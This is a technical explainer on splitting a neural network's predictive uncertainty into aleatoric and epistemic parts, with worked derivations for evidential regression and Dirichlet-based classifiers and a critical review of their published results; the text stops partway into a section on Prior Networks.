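# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a neural network's predictive distribution, and when their ratio is meaningful

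## Two kinds of uncertainty and distributions over distributions

A neural network that predicts a number or a category can also estimate how uncertain the prediction is. Researchers divide this uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty (A) comes from noise in the outcome, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty (E) comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. The ratio of E to A indicates how much of a prediction's uncertainty more data could remove. The two terms are older than machine learning, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two notions of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief.

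Two thermometers show the difference. A noisy thermometer scatters around the true temperature with a variance of 4 squared degrees, and an engineer reads it 400 times in a room that stays equally warm. The average of the readings fixes the true temperature to within a variance of 4/400 = 0.01, but the next reading will scatter as widely as all the others. For a forecast of that next reading, A is 4 and E is 0.01. A precise thermometer has a noise variance of only 0.04, and the engineer reads it once. Everything the engineer knows about the temperature then rests on a single reading with a variance of 0.04, so A and E are both 0.04. (The arithmetic assumes that the engineer knows the noise variance and had no idea of the temperature beforehand.)

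The forecast for the noisy thermometer is much less certain, with a total variance of 4.01 compared with 0.08 for the precise one. But 400 more readings would reduce the noisy thermometer's total only to 4.005, whereas one more reading would reduce the precise thermometer's to 0.06. The ratio E/A is 1/400 for the noisy thermometer and 1 for the precise one. It equals one divided by the number of readings, regardless of the noise.

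The same distinction applies to categorical outcomes. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word. They concede that, as Bayesian statisticians often point out, the source of the doubt may not matter to somebody who has to decide at once. It matters when the decision-maker can refuse, wait or collect more data. The distinction also presupposes a fixed set of input features and a fixed class of models, since an added feature can explain what previously looked like noise.

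### Why a single distribution is not enough

A first-order distribution is a distribution over outcomes. A regression network that outputs a mean and a variance describes a Gaussian, and a classifier outputs one probability for each class. Such a forecast for the next thermometer reading could have a variance of 0.08 with the precise thermometer after one reading, when E makes up half of the variance, or with a thermometer whose noise variance is 0.08 after a hundred thousand readings, when E makes up almost none of it.

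How to interpret the variance depends on how the forecast was produced. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, observe that a single probabilistic model captures aleatoric uncertainty but represents no uncertainty about the distribution it predicts. Its output therefore omits epistemic uncertainty. If the forecast is instead an average over many plausible models, it includes both kinds of uncertainty, mixed together.

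Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the mixing with a coin. Someone who considers every probability of heads θ between 0 and 1 equally likely will average over them and predict heads with probability 1/2. Someone who knows that the coin is fair will also predict 1/2. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of evidential deep learning, describes the equivalent problem in a classifier with two overlapping classes. If the network gives each class 50 percent, the input may lie in the overlap, where the label really is ambiguous, or the network may have no basis for choosing.

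A second-order distribution is a distribution over first-order distributions, and its spread is meant to express epistemic uncertainty. For the coin, it is a curve over the possible values of θ, which is flat for the ignorant observer and a single spike at 1/2 for the informed one. For a Gaussian, it ranges over possible pairs of mean and variance. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that several kinds of method, including Bayesian posteriors, ensembles and evidential networks, share this mathematical object. The formulas for splitting total uncertainty therefore do not depend on which method produced the second-order distribution.

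### Splitting the total

The usual split in regression is the law of total variance:

Var[y] = E[Var[y|θ]] + Var[E[y|θ]]

Here y is the outcome at a given input, θ are the parameters of the first-order distribution, and Var is variance. E followed by a square bracket is an average, and E alone is epistemic uncertainty. The inner mean and variance are taken over y with θ fixed, and the outer ones over the second-order distribution of θ. So A is E[Var[y|θ]], the average noise, and E is Var[E[y|θ]], which measures how much the mean varies with θ.

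To derive the identity, let m be the mean of y at a fixed θ and v its variance. The average of y² at that θ is v + m². Averaging this over θ and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives Var[y] = E[v] + E[m²] − (E[m])², where the last two terms together are the variance of m.

Suppose two equally plausible models predict a temperature, one giving 18 degrees with a variance of 1 and the other 22 degrees with a variance of 3. The average variance, A, is 2 and the variance of the two means, E, is 4, so the total is 6. If both models instead predicted 20 degrees with a variance of 6, the total would be the same, but E would be zero.

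Classification more often uses entropy. The Shannon entropy of a list of class probabilities, H[p] = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. The corresponding identity is

H[E[p(y|θ)]] = E[H[p(y|θ)]] + I(y; θ)

The left-hand side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or total uncertainty. E[H[p(y|θ)]] is the average of the entropies at each fixed θ and corresponds to A. I(y; θ) is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is how much an observer would expect to learn about θ from seeing y, and it corresponds to E. This term is zero if all plausible values of θ give the same prediction, because seeing the outcome then cannot help to choose between them.

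For the coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the two identities give the following values.

| Knowledge of the coin | Measure | Total | A | E | E/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every θ equally likely | Variance | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| Every θ equally likely | Entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Certainly fair | Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainly fair | Entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

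Both measures distinguish the two observers, who have the same total uncertainty. However, the measures give different ratios, so a ratio means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

The two splits are nevertheless closely related. Hofman and colleagues define E as the expected reduction in a predictor's loss from knowing the true θ before predicting. This definition yields the entropy identity under logarithmic loss, and the variance identity summed over the classes under the Brier loss, which is the squared error of the class probabilities. Under both losses, E is zero only if the second-order distribution is concentrated at a single point. But under a loss that only counts wrong labels, E can be zero even when the plausible models disagree about the probabilities, as long as they all favour the same class.

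Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived both splits for Bayesian neural networks and tested whether the separation is useful. In one problem, they sampled 750 inputs clustered around three values and made the outcome's noise level vary with the input. Mutual information was high between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy did not single out those regions.

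They then used each measure to choose which new points to label, over 150 rounds. On the problem with varying noise, choosing by mutual information gave a test log-likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 for total entropy (higher is better). On a simulated control task, mutual information gave 1.18 and total entropy 0.57. On a third problem, where E and the total rose together, the two measures gave nearly the same results. These were small networks on toy problems, and the quality of the split depended on how the researchers approximated the distribution over the weights. One setting gave results similar to those of a reference method that needs much more computation, but others did not.

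### Pseudo-counts

Both identities take the second-order distribution as given. Evidential methods choose it from families whose parameters behave like observation counts, and a coin is again the simplest example.

We can describe the belief about θ by a beta distribution, whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1−θ)^(b−1). If we then toss the coin and observe h heads and t tails, the probability of those tosses given θ is θ^h(1−θ)^t. By Bayes' rule, the updated belief is proportional to the product of these two expressions, θ^(a+h−1)(1−θ)^(b+t−1). This is another beta distribution, so updating the belief only requires adding h to a and t to b. A prior that keeps its form in this way is called conjugate to the data model.

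Real heads add to a, so a can be read as a number of imagined heads and b as a number of imagined tails. These numbers are called pseudo-counts or, in the evidential literature, evidence. The expected probability of heads is a / (a + b), and the larger a + b is, the less new tosses change the belief. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) gives an example of two heads in five tosses. Starting from one imagined head and one imagined tail, the counts become 3 and 4. The expected probability of heads drops from 0.50 to 0.43, and the standard deviation of the belief shrinks from 0.29 to 0.17. Starting from fifty of each, the same tosses lower the expected probability only to 0.495.

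The conjugate family for outcomes with several classes is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one pseudo-count per class, and for a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance it is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. The thermometer example illustrates how such a count affects the ratio, since E was 1/400 of A after 400 readings.

### Sampling the second level or predicting it

A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights. Exact averaging over millions of weights is not feasible, so practitioners draw a limited number of weight settings and run the network once with each. An ensemble uses several separately trained networks instead. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction with one network, switching off random parts each time. Each method produces a collection of first-order distributions that approximates the second-order one, and plain averages over the collection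 replace the expectations in both identities. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) sets this out for the entropy version. These methods take a lot of computation, and they underestimate E if the sampled networks are too alike.

Evidential deep learning avoids sampling by training one network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution, such as the pseudo-counts of a Dirichlet, in a single forward pass. The aleatoric and epistemic terms are then calculated from these parameters with a formula. Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the method's appeal by comparing an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout predictions and one evidential network on the Iris data, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. For a test flower far from all the training data, the ensemble and dropout predictions still favoured two of the species,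 while the evidential network's second-order distribution was spread almost evenly over all possible class probabilities.

That is one flower in a very simple dataset. The same survey warns that this behaviour is an ideal, which the usual way of training a network does not reward. This is because the coin's counts came from tosses, whereas an evidential network has to produce counts even for inputs that were not in its training data, where there is nothing to count. The training procedure determines these counts, and they enter the formulas as pseudo-counts whether or not they correspond to any amount of data.

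### The ratio, and a test of ranking

The ratio E/A normally compares two variances. The ratio of standard deviations is its square root, which is 1/20 for the noisy thermometer instead of 1/400. Some papers report the inverse, A/E. The epistemic share, E/(A+E), contains the same information but stays between 0 and 1. It is 0.0025 for the noisy thermometer and 0.5 for the precise one. Neither the ratio nor the share measures how good a forecast is. The precise thermometer has the higher ratio, although its total variance is about one-fiftieth of the noisy thermometer's.

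Nobody can look up the correct value of E for a photograph, so researchers usually test it indirectly. One test uses out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe such inputs as the standard case of ignorance, so E should be higher on them than on familiar inputs. The familiar inputs in their benchmark are pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the unfamiliar ones include close-ups of textures and pictures of plants and animals from another collection.

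The usual score for this test is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that an uncertainty measure is higher for a randomly chosen OOD input than for a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three familiar inputs have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs have values of 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD input has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

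AUROC depends only on the order in which a measure ranks the inputs. The ratio and the epistemic share always get the same AUROC, because one rises whenever the other does. Multiplying every value of E by a thousand would not change the AUROC either, so even a perfect AUROC does not show that E has the right magnitude.

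## Regression: reading both terms from four outputs

An ordinary regression network has one output for each quantity it predicts. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019; presented at NeurIPS 2020) uses four, and short formulas convert them into a prediction, an aleatoric term and an epistemic term. Later methods, such as the one in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024), keep its constraints on the outputs and its formulas for both uncertainty terms.

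### From four outputs to a second-order distribution

The four outputs are the parameters γ, ν, α and β of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. The last layer of the network produces four unrestricted numbers. The first is γ, the predicted value, which can be any number and is left unchanged. ν and β must be positive, so the network applies the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), which is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large z. For α, the network adds 1 to the softplus, so α always exceeds 1. For example, raw outputs of 2, 3.98, 1.85 and 8 become γ = 2, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8 after rounding.

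These parameters describe how an outcome y could arise in three steps:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ | σ² ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)

y | μ, σ² ~ N(μ, σ²)

Here N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The first two lines together are the second-order distribution, which covers the noise variance and a mean whose spread depends on that variance. The third line is the first-order distribution, which covers the outcome. The inverse-gamma distribution is defined on the positive numbers, with a density proportional to (σ²)^(−α−1) e^(−β/σ²). A larger β shifts it towards larger variances, and a larger α shifts it towards smaller ones and makes it narrower relative to its mean.

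The normal-inverse-gamma distribution is conjugate to the Gaussian, so ν and α behave like the counts of imagined coin tosses. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, shows that after n real observations, ν becomes ν + n, α becomes α + n/2, and γ becomes the average of its old value and the mean of the observations, weighted by ν and n. Murphy therefore describes ν (his κ₀) as the equivalent sample size of the prior. Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, use the same rule to interpret ν as the number of imagined measurements of the mean and 2α as the number of imagined measurements of the variance.

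### The two terms and their ratio

A is the average noise variance, E[σ²]. Writing s for σ², the full inverse-gamma density is (β^α/Γ(α)) s^(−α−1) e^(−β/s), where the gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. To get the average, we multiply this density by s and integrate. The extra factor turns s^(−α−1) into s^(−α), which gives the shape of an inverse-gamma density with α − 1 in place of α. Its integral is Γ(α−1)/β^(α−1), so

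A = E[σ²] = (β^α/Γ(α)) · (Γ(α−1)/β^(α−1)) = β/(α−1)

The last step uses Γ(α) = (α−1)Γ(α−1). The integral is infinite for α ≤ 1, so the activation function for α adds 1.

E is the variance of the mean, Var[μ]. The law of total variance holds for μ as well as for y, this time with σ² fixed first:

E = Var[μ] = E[Var[μ|σ²]] + Var[E[μ|σ²]] = E[σ²/ν] + Var[γ] = β/(ν(α−1))

Var[γ] is zero because μ has the same mean, γ, at every value of σ². (The supplement to *Deep Evidential Regression* has a sign error in an intermediate step of its own derivation, but it arrives at the same formula.)

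Dividing E by A cancels both α and β:

E/A = 1/ν

This holds exactly for every permitted set of parameters. The epistemic share is 1/(1+ν), and the ratio of the two standard deviations is 1/√ν. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) uses the ratio of standard deviations. The cancellation occurs because the second line of the model makes the variance of μ proportional to the noise variance. Murphy considers this reasonable because σ² sets the scale of measurement, so prior knowledge of the mean is equivalent to a certain number of observations on that scale. The two thermometers followed the same rule, with the actual number of readings in place of ν.

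With γ = 2, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, A is 8/2 = 4 and E is 8/(4·2) = 1. The total variance is 5 and the ratio E/A is 0.25. The following table changes one parameter at a time.

| Change | ν | α | β | A | E | Total | E/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Larger β | 4 | 3 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Larger α | 4 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Smaller ν | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
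| Larger ν | 40 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.025 |

In Bayesian updating, the ratio can move independently of the two terms. Suppose the first row describes an observer's belief and the next observation is 7, five units above the predicted value. ν rises to 5, α to 3.5 and β to 18, because β grows with the squared prediction error. A then rises from 4 to 7.2 and E from 1 to 1.44, since the observer now has reason to think the noise is larger. If the observation is instead 2, exactly as predicted, β stays at 8, so A falls to 3.2 and E to 0.64. In both cases the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.2, because it depends only on the number of observations. An evidential network computes ν directly from the input and does no such updating at prediction time.

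### The predictive distribution

The training data contain outcomes but no values of μ or σ², so training needs the distribution of y alone. This requires averaging over both unknowns, and it is easiest to start with μ. At a fixed σ², y is the sum of μ, with variance σ²/ν, and independent noise with variance σ². The sum is again Gaussian:

y | σ² ~ N(γ, σ²(1+ν)/ν)

The second step averages over σ². Leaving out constant factors, we multiply this Gaussian density by the inverse-gamma density and integrate over s:

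p(y) ∝ ∫ s^(−α−3/2) exp(−[β + ν(y−γ)²/(2(1+ν))]/s) ds

The integrand again has the shape of an inverse-gamma density, now with α + 1/2 in place of α and the square bracket in place of β. Its integral is proportional to the bracket raised to the power −(α + 1/2). Dividing the bracket by β, another constant factor at fixed parameters, gives

p(y) ∝ [1 + ν(y−γ)²/(2β(1+ν))]^(−(2α+1)/2)

This is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. A t-distribution with k degrees of freedom, centre γ and squared scale w² has density proportional to [1 + (y−γ)²/(kw²)]^(−(k+1)/2). Matching the exponents gives k = 2α, and matching the terms inside the brackets gives w² = β(1+ν)/(να).

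Murphy (2007), in *Normal Gamma model*, states the variance of such a distribution as kw²/(k−2) for k above 2. Since α exceeds 1, the condition always holds, and the variance is

(2α/(2α−2)) · β(1+ν)/(να) = β(1+ν)/(ν(α−1)) = β/(α−1) + β/(ν(α−1)) = A + E

The predictive variance is therefore exactly the sum of the two terms. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024), a review for chemists and materials scientists, uses this sum as the method's measure of total uncertainty.

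In the worked example, the t-distribution has 6 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 40/12 ≈ 3.33, so its variance is again (6/4)·3.33 = 5. Its central 95 percent interval runs from about −2.5 to 6.5, almost the same as for a Gaussian with variance 5. The heavier tails show further out, where the 99 percent interval reaches 6.8 units either side of the centre, compared with 5.8 for the Gaussian.

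### The training loss

The main part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the observed outcome under this t-distribution:

NLL = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(y−γ)² + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α+½)), with Ω = 2β(1+ν)

A lower value means that the network assigned a higher probability density to the observed target. Dai and colleagues classify minimizing this value as evidence approximation, which chooses the parameters of a prior to make the data as probable as possible after averaging over that prior. The usual version chooses one set of parameters for a whole dataset, while an evidential network outputs a separate set for every input. Meinert and Lavin point out that, strictly speaking, training therefore fits each t-distribution to a single data point. Nearby inputs share information only because the same network weights produce all the parameters.

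Amini and colleagues add a penalty to this term, so the full loss for one training example is

Loss = NLL + λ|y−γ|(2ν+α)

The last factor is their measure of total evidence, and λ is a constant that the practitioner chooses before training. The penalty is large when the error and the total evidence are both large. Training can reduce it either by correcting γ or by lowering ν and α, which widens the second-order distribution. When predictions are accurate, the evidence can stay high with almost no penalty.

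In the worked example, the predicted value is 2. If the outcome is also 2, the NLL is 1.56 and the penalty is zero. If the outcome is 5, the NLL is 2.86 and the penalty is 3·(8+3) = 33 before multiplication by λ. The penalty then adds 0.33 to the loss with λ = 0.01, and 3.3 with λ = 0.1, which is more than the NLL.

The penalty was meant to remove evidence for wrong predictions. Earlier evidential classifiers did this by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between their output and a distribution with no evidence. This does not work for regression, because the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with no evidence (ν = α = 0) is undefined. Amini and colleagues tried a reference distribution with a tiny amount of evidence ε, but the results were so sensitive to ε that no value of λ had the desired effect. They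 used the error-weighted penalty instead. Meinert and Lavin later showed that the NLL alone cannot determine ν, but the penalty was not introduced to solve that problem.

Meinert and Lavin also object to the weights in 2ν+α. If ν counts measurements of the mean and 2α counts measurements of the variance, the total should be ν+2α. The two sums are close in the worked example (11 and 10), but they penalise ν and α in different proportions, and adjusting λ cannot correct this. The choice of weights therefore directly affects the ratio, which is 1/ν.

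Another difficulty is that |y−γ| includes noise. Even a network that predicts the true mean will have an average absolute error of about 0.8σ under Gaussian noise, so the penalty is larger where the data are noisier. A reviewer suspected that the method therefore confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. Amini and colleagues disagreed and added an experiment with a cubic function whose noise increases towards the middle of the training range. They report that the network separated the two terms there, but they had replaced the absolute error in the penalty with the standard score, the error relative to the predicted spread. The result therefore supports the modified loss, not the one they used elsewhere.

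### The original results

In the simplest test, a toy problem, Amini and colleagues trained on y = x³ plus Gaussian noise for inputs between −4 and 4 and examined the predictions between −6 and 6. They give the noise as N(0, 3), which Meinert and colleagues take to mean a standard deviation of 3. With λ = 0.01, E was small within the training range and grew outside it, as it should where there are no data. Amini and colleagues showed this in plots and gave no numerical score. Meinert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 random initialisations and also found large values of E outside the training range, with some variation between runs. They regard the method as a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty.

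The second test used nine standard tabular datasets, for tasks such as predicting Boston house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. Amini and colleagues split each dataset randomly into training and test data 20 times and trained a new network each time. They compared the averages with published results for Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, both with five samples. The evidential network had the lowest average NLL on seven datasets. On the other two, energy and power, ensembles had a lower NLL by 0.01 and 0.02, which is within the margin of error. The evidential network's advantage was clear on the protein data, where its NLL was 2.63, against 2.83 for ensembles and 2.89 for dropout. It took about 1 millisecond to make a prediction, compared with 3 to 4 for the other methods, even though these ran their five samples in parallel.

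The evidential network did less well on point predictions, where dropout had the lowest average root-mean-square error (RMSE) on six of the nine datasets, including concrete (5.23 against 5.85) and energy (1.66 against 2.06). The evidential network's better NLL must therefore come largely from the predicted spread and the shape of the distribution. Some of it may be due to the heavy tails of the t-distribution, which reduce the penalty for occasional large errors. In the worked example, an outcome 10 units from the prediction has an NLL of 7.8, compared with 11.7 under a Gaussian with the same variance. The NLL also depends only on the predictive distribution of y, so a good score supports the total uncertainty but not its division into A and E.

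For a larger test, Amini and colleagues trained networks to estimate depth from single photographs. They used the NYU Depth v2 dataset, with more than 27,000 pairs of colour images and depth maps of indoor rooms, and held back separate scenes for testing. The evidential network output four maps per image, giving every pixel its own γ, ν, α and β. They set λ to 0.1 and trained each model three times.

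The main score was calibration error. If a regression model is well calibrated, its 90 percent intervals contain about 90 percent of the observed depths, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration error summarises the mismatch between stated and observed coverage over many confidence levels, and zero is ideal. The table lists it with accuracy, NLL and speed for the versions with five samples.

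| Method | Calibration error | RMSE | NLL | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.033 | 0.024 | −1.128 | 0.003 |
| Ensemble | 0.048 | 0.023 | −1.077 | 0.010 |
| Dropout | 0.126 | 0.031 | −1.227 | 0.031 |

The evidential network was the best calibrated and the fastest, and it needed a fifth of the ensemble's parameters. The differences in NLL are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.3 for each method. The evidential network's errors fell steadily as the researchers discarded the pixels with the highest uncertainty. Its aleatoric maps resembled those of an ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance, and had high values at mirrors and in dark areas.

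Amini and colleagues present the calibration curves as a test of epistemic uncertainty. But observed depths differ from predictions because of both noise and lack of knowledge, so the proportion of depths inside an interval can only show whether the interval has the right total width. A model could pass with E much too large if A were too small by the same amount. The paper's tests on outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset bear more directly on E because the inputs are unfamiliar.

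### The choice of λ

All of these results depend on λ. Amini and colleagues state that λ = 0 makes the network overconfident and that too high a value inflates its uncertainty. On the cubic problem, E outside the training range shrank towards zero as they reduced λ and grew as they increased it, while A stayed about the same. The ratio at those inputs therefore changed with a setting unrelated to the amount of data. They considered λ = 0.01 a good value for this problem but used 0.1 for the depth images.

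"Deep Evidential Regression" lists tuning λ among the method's primary limitations and suggests that a different optimisation scheme might balance the two parts of the loss. Tuning λ for unfamiliar inputs is hard without examples of them. On the cubic problem, the researchers could check whether E grew beyond the training range, but a practitioner with only familiar data can't.

In their published response to the reviewers, Amini and colleagues also agreed that the method cannot guarantee a high E far from the training data. They accepted that the penalty responds to evidence for a wrong value, not to a lack of evidence. Computing the penalty requires an error against an observed outcome, and regions without training data have no observed outcomes. E in those regions depends on how the network extrapolates ν, α and β from what it learned elsewhere.

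## Classification: reading both terms from Dirichlet parameters

An evidential classifier for K classes outputs K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities p₁ to p_K. Its density is proportional to the product of p_k^(α_k−1) over all classes. With two classes, this is the beta distribution from the coin example. Each α_k is the pseudo-count of one class, and the pseudo-counts sum to α₀. The mean probability of class k is m_k = α_k/α₀, and the network predicts the class with the highest mean.

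### The variance version

Let y_k be 1 if the outcome belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. At fixed class probabilities, y_k has mean p_k and variance p_k(1−p_k). The law of total variance then gives A_k = E[p_k(1−p_k)] and E_k = Var[p_k], and both depend on the average of p_k². This average is the probability that two outcomes in a row belong to class k. The first does so with probability α_k/α₀. Observing it adds 1 to both α_k and α₀, so the next one does so with probability (α_k+1)/(α₀+1). Hence

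E[p_k²] = m_k(α_k+1)/(α₀+1)

A_k = m_k − E[p_k²] = m_k(1−m_k) · α₀/(α₀+1)

E_k = E[p_k²] − m_k² = m_k(1−m_k) · 1/(α₀+1)

The ratio E/A is therefore 1/α₀ for every class, and it remains 1/α₀ when each term is summed over the classes. *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Duan, Caffo and colleagues, 2023) obtains the same result from the covariance matrix of the outcome and points out that the variance version can also be applied to each class separately. A picture that could show a car or a truck has a high variance for those two classes and almost none for cats and dogs, whereas entropy gives only one number for the whole picture.

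The count α₀ is the counterpart of ν in regression. Lowering ν raises the total variance of a regression forecast, but lowering α₀ at a fixed mean only moves uncertainty from A to E, because A_k and E_k add up to m_k(1−m_k), which does not contain α₀.

### The entropy version

Here A is the average of −Σ p_k ln p_k over the Dirichlet distribution. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by p_k raises one exponent by 1, which gives another Dirichlet density, with α_k+1 in place of α_k, times the constant m_k. The average of ln p_k under a Dirichlet distribution is ψ(α_k) − ψ(α₀), where the digamma function ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. Combining the two steps gives

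A = Σ m_k [ψ(α₀+1) − ψ(α_k+1)]

E = −Σ m_k ln m_k − A

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, derive these formulas for the expected entropy and the mutual information.

For whole-number counts, the difference of digammas is the sum 1/(α_k+1) + … + 1/α₀. For Dirichlet(1,1), the flat belief about a coin, the only term is 1/2, so A is 0.5 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The total is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which leaves 0.193 for E. For Dirichlet(10,10), the sum runs from 1/11 to 1/20, so A is 0.669 and E is 0.024. The table also includes a Dirichlet distribution with the same α₀ but a lopsided mean, and a flat one for ten classes. The variances in the table are summed over the classes.

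| Dirichlet | α₀ | A (variance) | E (variance) | E/A (variance) | A (nats) | E (nats) | E/A (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.39 |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| (19, 1) | 20 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.177 | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| Ten ones | 10 | 0.818 | 0.082 | 0.1 | 1.929 | 0.374 | 0.19 |

The rows for (10, 10) and (19, 1) have the same amount of evidence and the same variance ratio, but the entropy ratio is more than three times as high for (19, 1). The approximation ψ(x+1) ≈ ln x + 1/(2x), which is accurate for large x, reduces E to about (K−1)/(2α₀), regardless of the mean. But A approaches zero as one class becomes nearly certain, so a high entropy ratio can result from either little evidence or an input with little noise.

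### The ceiling of 1/K and the vacuity score

Many evidential classifiers set α_k = e_k + 1, following *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018). Here e_k is the nonnegative evidence that the network outputs for class k. With no evidence for any class, every α_k is 1 and the Dirichlet distribution is flat. This gives α₀ its minimum value, K, so the variance ratio cannot exceed 1/K.

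With ten classes, the ceiling on the variance ratio is 0.1, so ten elevenths (91 percent) of the variance counts as noise even when the network has no evidence. With a thousand classes, the figure is 99.9 percent. The entropy ratio of a flat Dirichlet distribution also falls as classes are added, though more slowly, from 0.39 with two classes to 0.19 with ten and 0.065 with a thousand. The same ratio can therefore reflect different amounts of evidence, depending on the number of classes. For example, a variance ratio of 0.1 means no evidence with ten classes but eight units of evidence with two.

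The ceiling comes from the added 1. If ten parameters of 0.1 each represent no evidence, α₀ is 1 and the ratio is 1. However, a Dirichlet with parameters this small has most of its density near the corners, where one class has almost all the probability. It describes a belief that the input is unambiguous but its class is unknown, which is more specific than having no idea.

Sensoy and colleagues use a score that avoids the ceiling. Their method builds on subjective logic, a theory in which an opinion divides a total mass of 1 between beliefs in the individual classes and an uncommitted remainder. Class k receives the belief e_k/α₀, and the remainder is

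u = K/α₀

*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "vacuity" for uncertainty from a lack of evidence, and classifies it as epistemic because more evidence can reduce it. Vacuity is also the usual name for u.

Vacuity is K times the variance ratio. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a network has 40 units of evidence for one of ten classes and none for the others. One Dirichlet parameter is therefore 41 and the other nine are 1, so α₀ is 50, vacuity is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.02. For a fixed set of classes, vacuity and the ratio rank all inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

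However, vacuity can rank inputs differently from E. If the 40 units of evidence are spread evenly over the ten classes, every parameter is 5 and vacuity is still 0.2, but the epistemic variance summed over the classes is 0.018, compared with 0.006 when one class has all the evidence.

### Evidence with a penalty

Everything so far takes the parameters as given. Sensoy and colleagues obtain them by replacing the last layer of an ordinary classifier, the softmax function that turns outputs into probabilities, with a function that returns non-negative evidence. They considered three fit terms for the loss. Two used logarithms or digammas of the counts, and in their experiments these produced excessive evidence and less stable results. They chose the expected squared error between the label and the class probabilities:

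Fit = Σ (y_k − m_k)² + Σ m_k(1−m_k)/(α₀+1)

The second sum is E in the variance version, so at a fixed mean the fit term falls as α₀ grows.

Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty to this, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat Dirichlet distribution. Before computing it, they set the parameter of the correct class to 1, so that only evidence for wrong classes counts. Suppose the parameters for three classes are 6, 3 and 1. If the first class is correct, the penalty is the divergence of (1, 3, 1) from (1, 1, 1), which is 0.63. If the second is correct, the parameters become (6, 1, 1) and the penalty is 1.50. They raise the weight of the penalty from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could push the network towards a flat output too early.

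When a handwritten 1 was rotated step by step, an ordinary network classified it with high confidence as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

Training with the penalty requires no unfamiliar inputs, but the penalty acts on errors, which also occur where familiar classes overlap. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, suspect that the penalty therefore lowers α₀ at noisy inputs and mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. In some of their text-classification tasks, α₀ alone predicted the correct class about as accurately as the network did. They found little or no such pattern in networks trained with unfamiliar inputs. This fits their explanation, although those networks also differ in ways other than the penalty.

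### Training on unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales train directly on OOD inputs. Their Prior Network sets α_k = e^(z_k), where z_k is the raw output for class k, so the mean m_k is the ordinary softmax probability. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, depends only on this mean. Multiplying every α_k by the same constant changes α₀ but not the mean, so cross-entropy cannot determine α₀.

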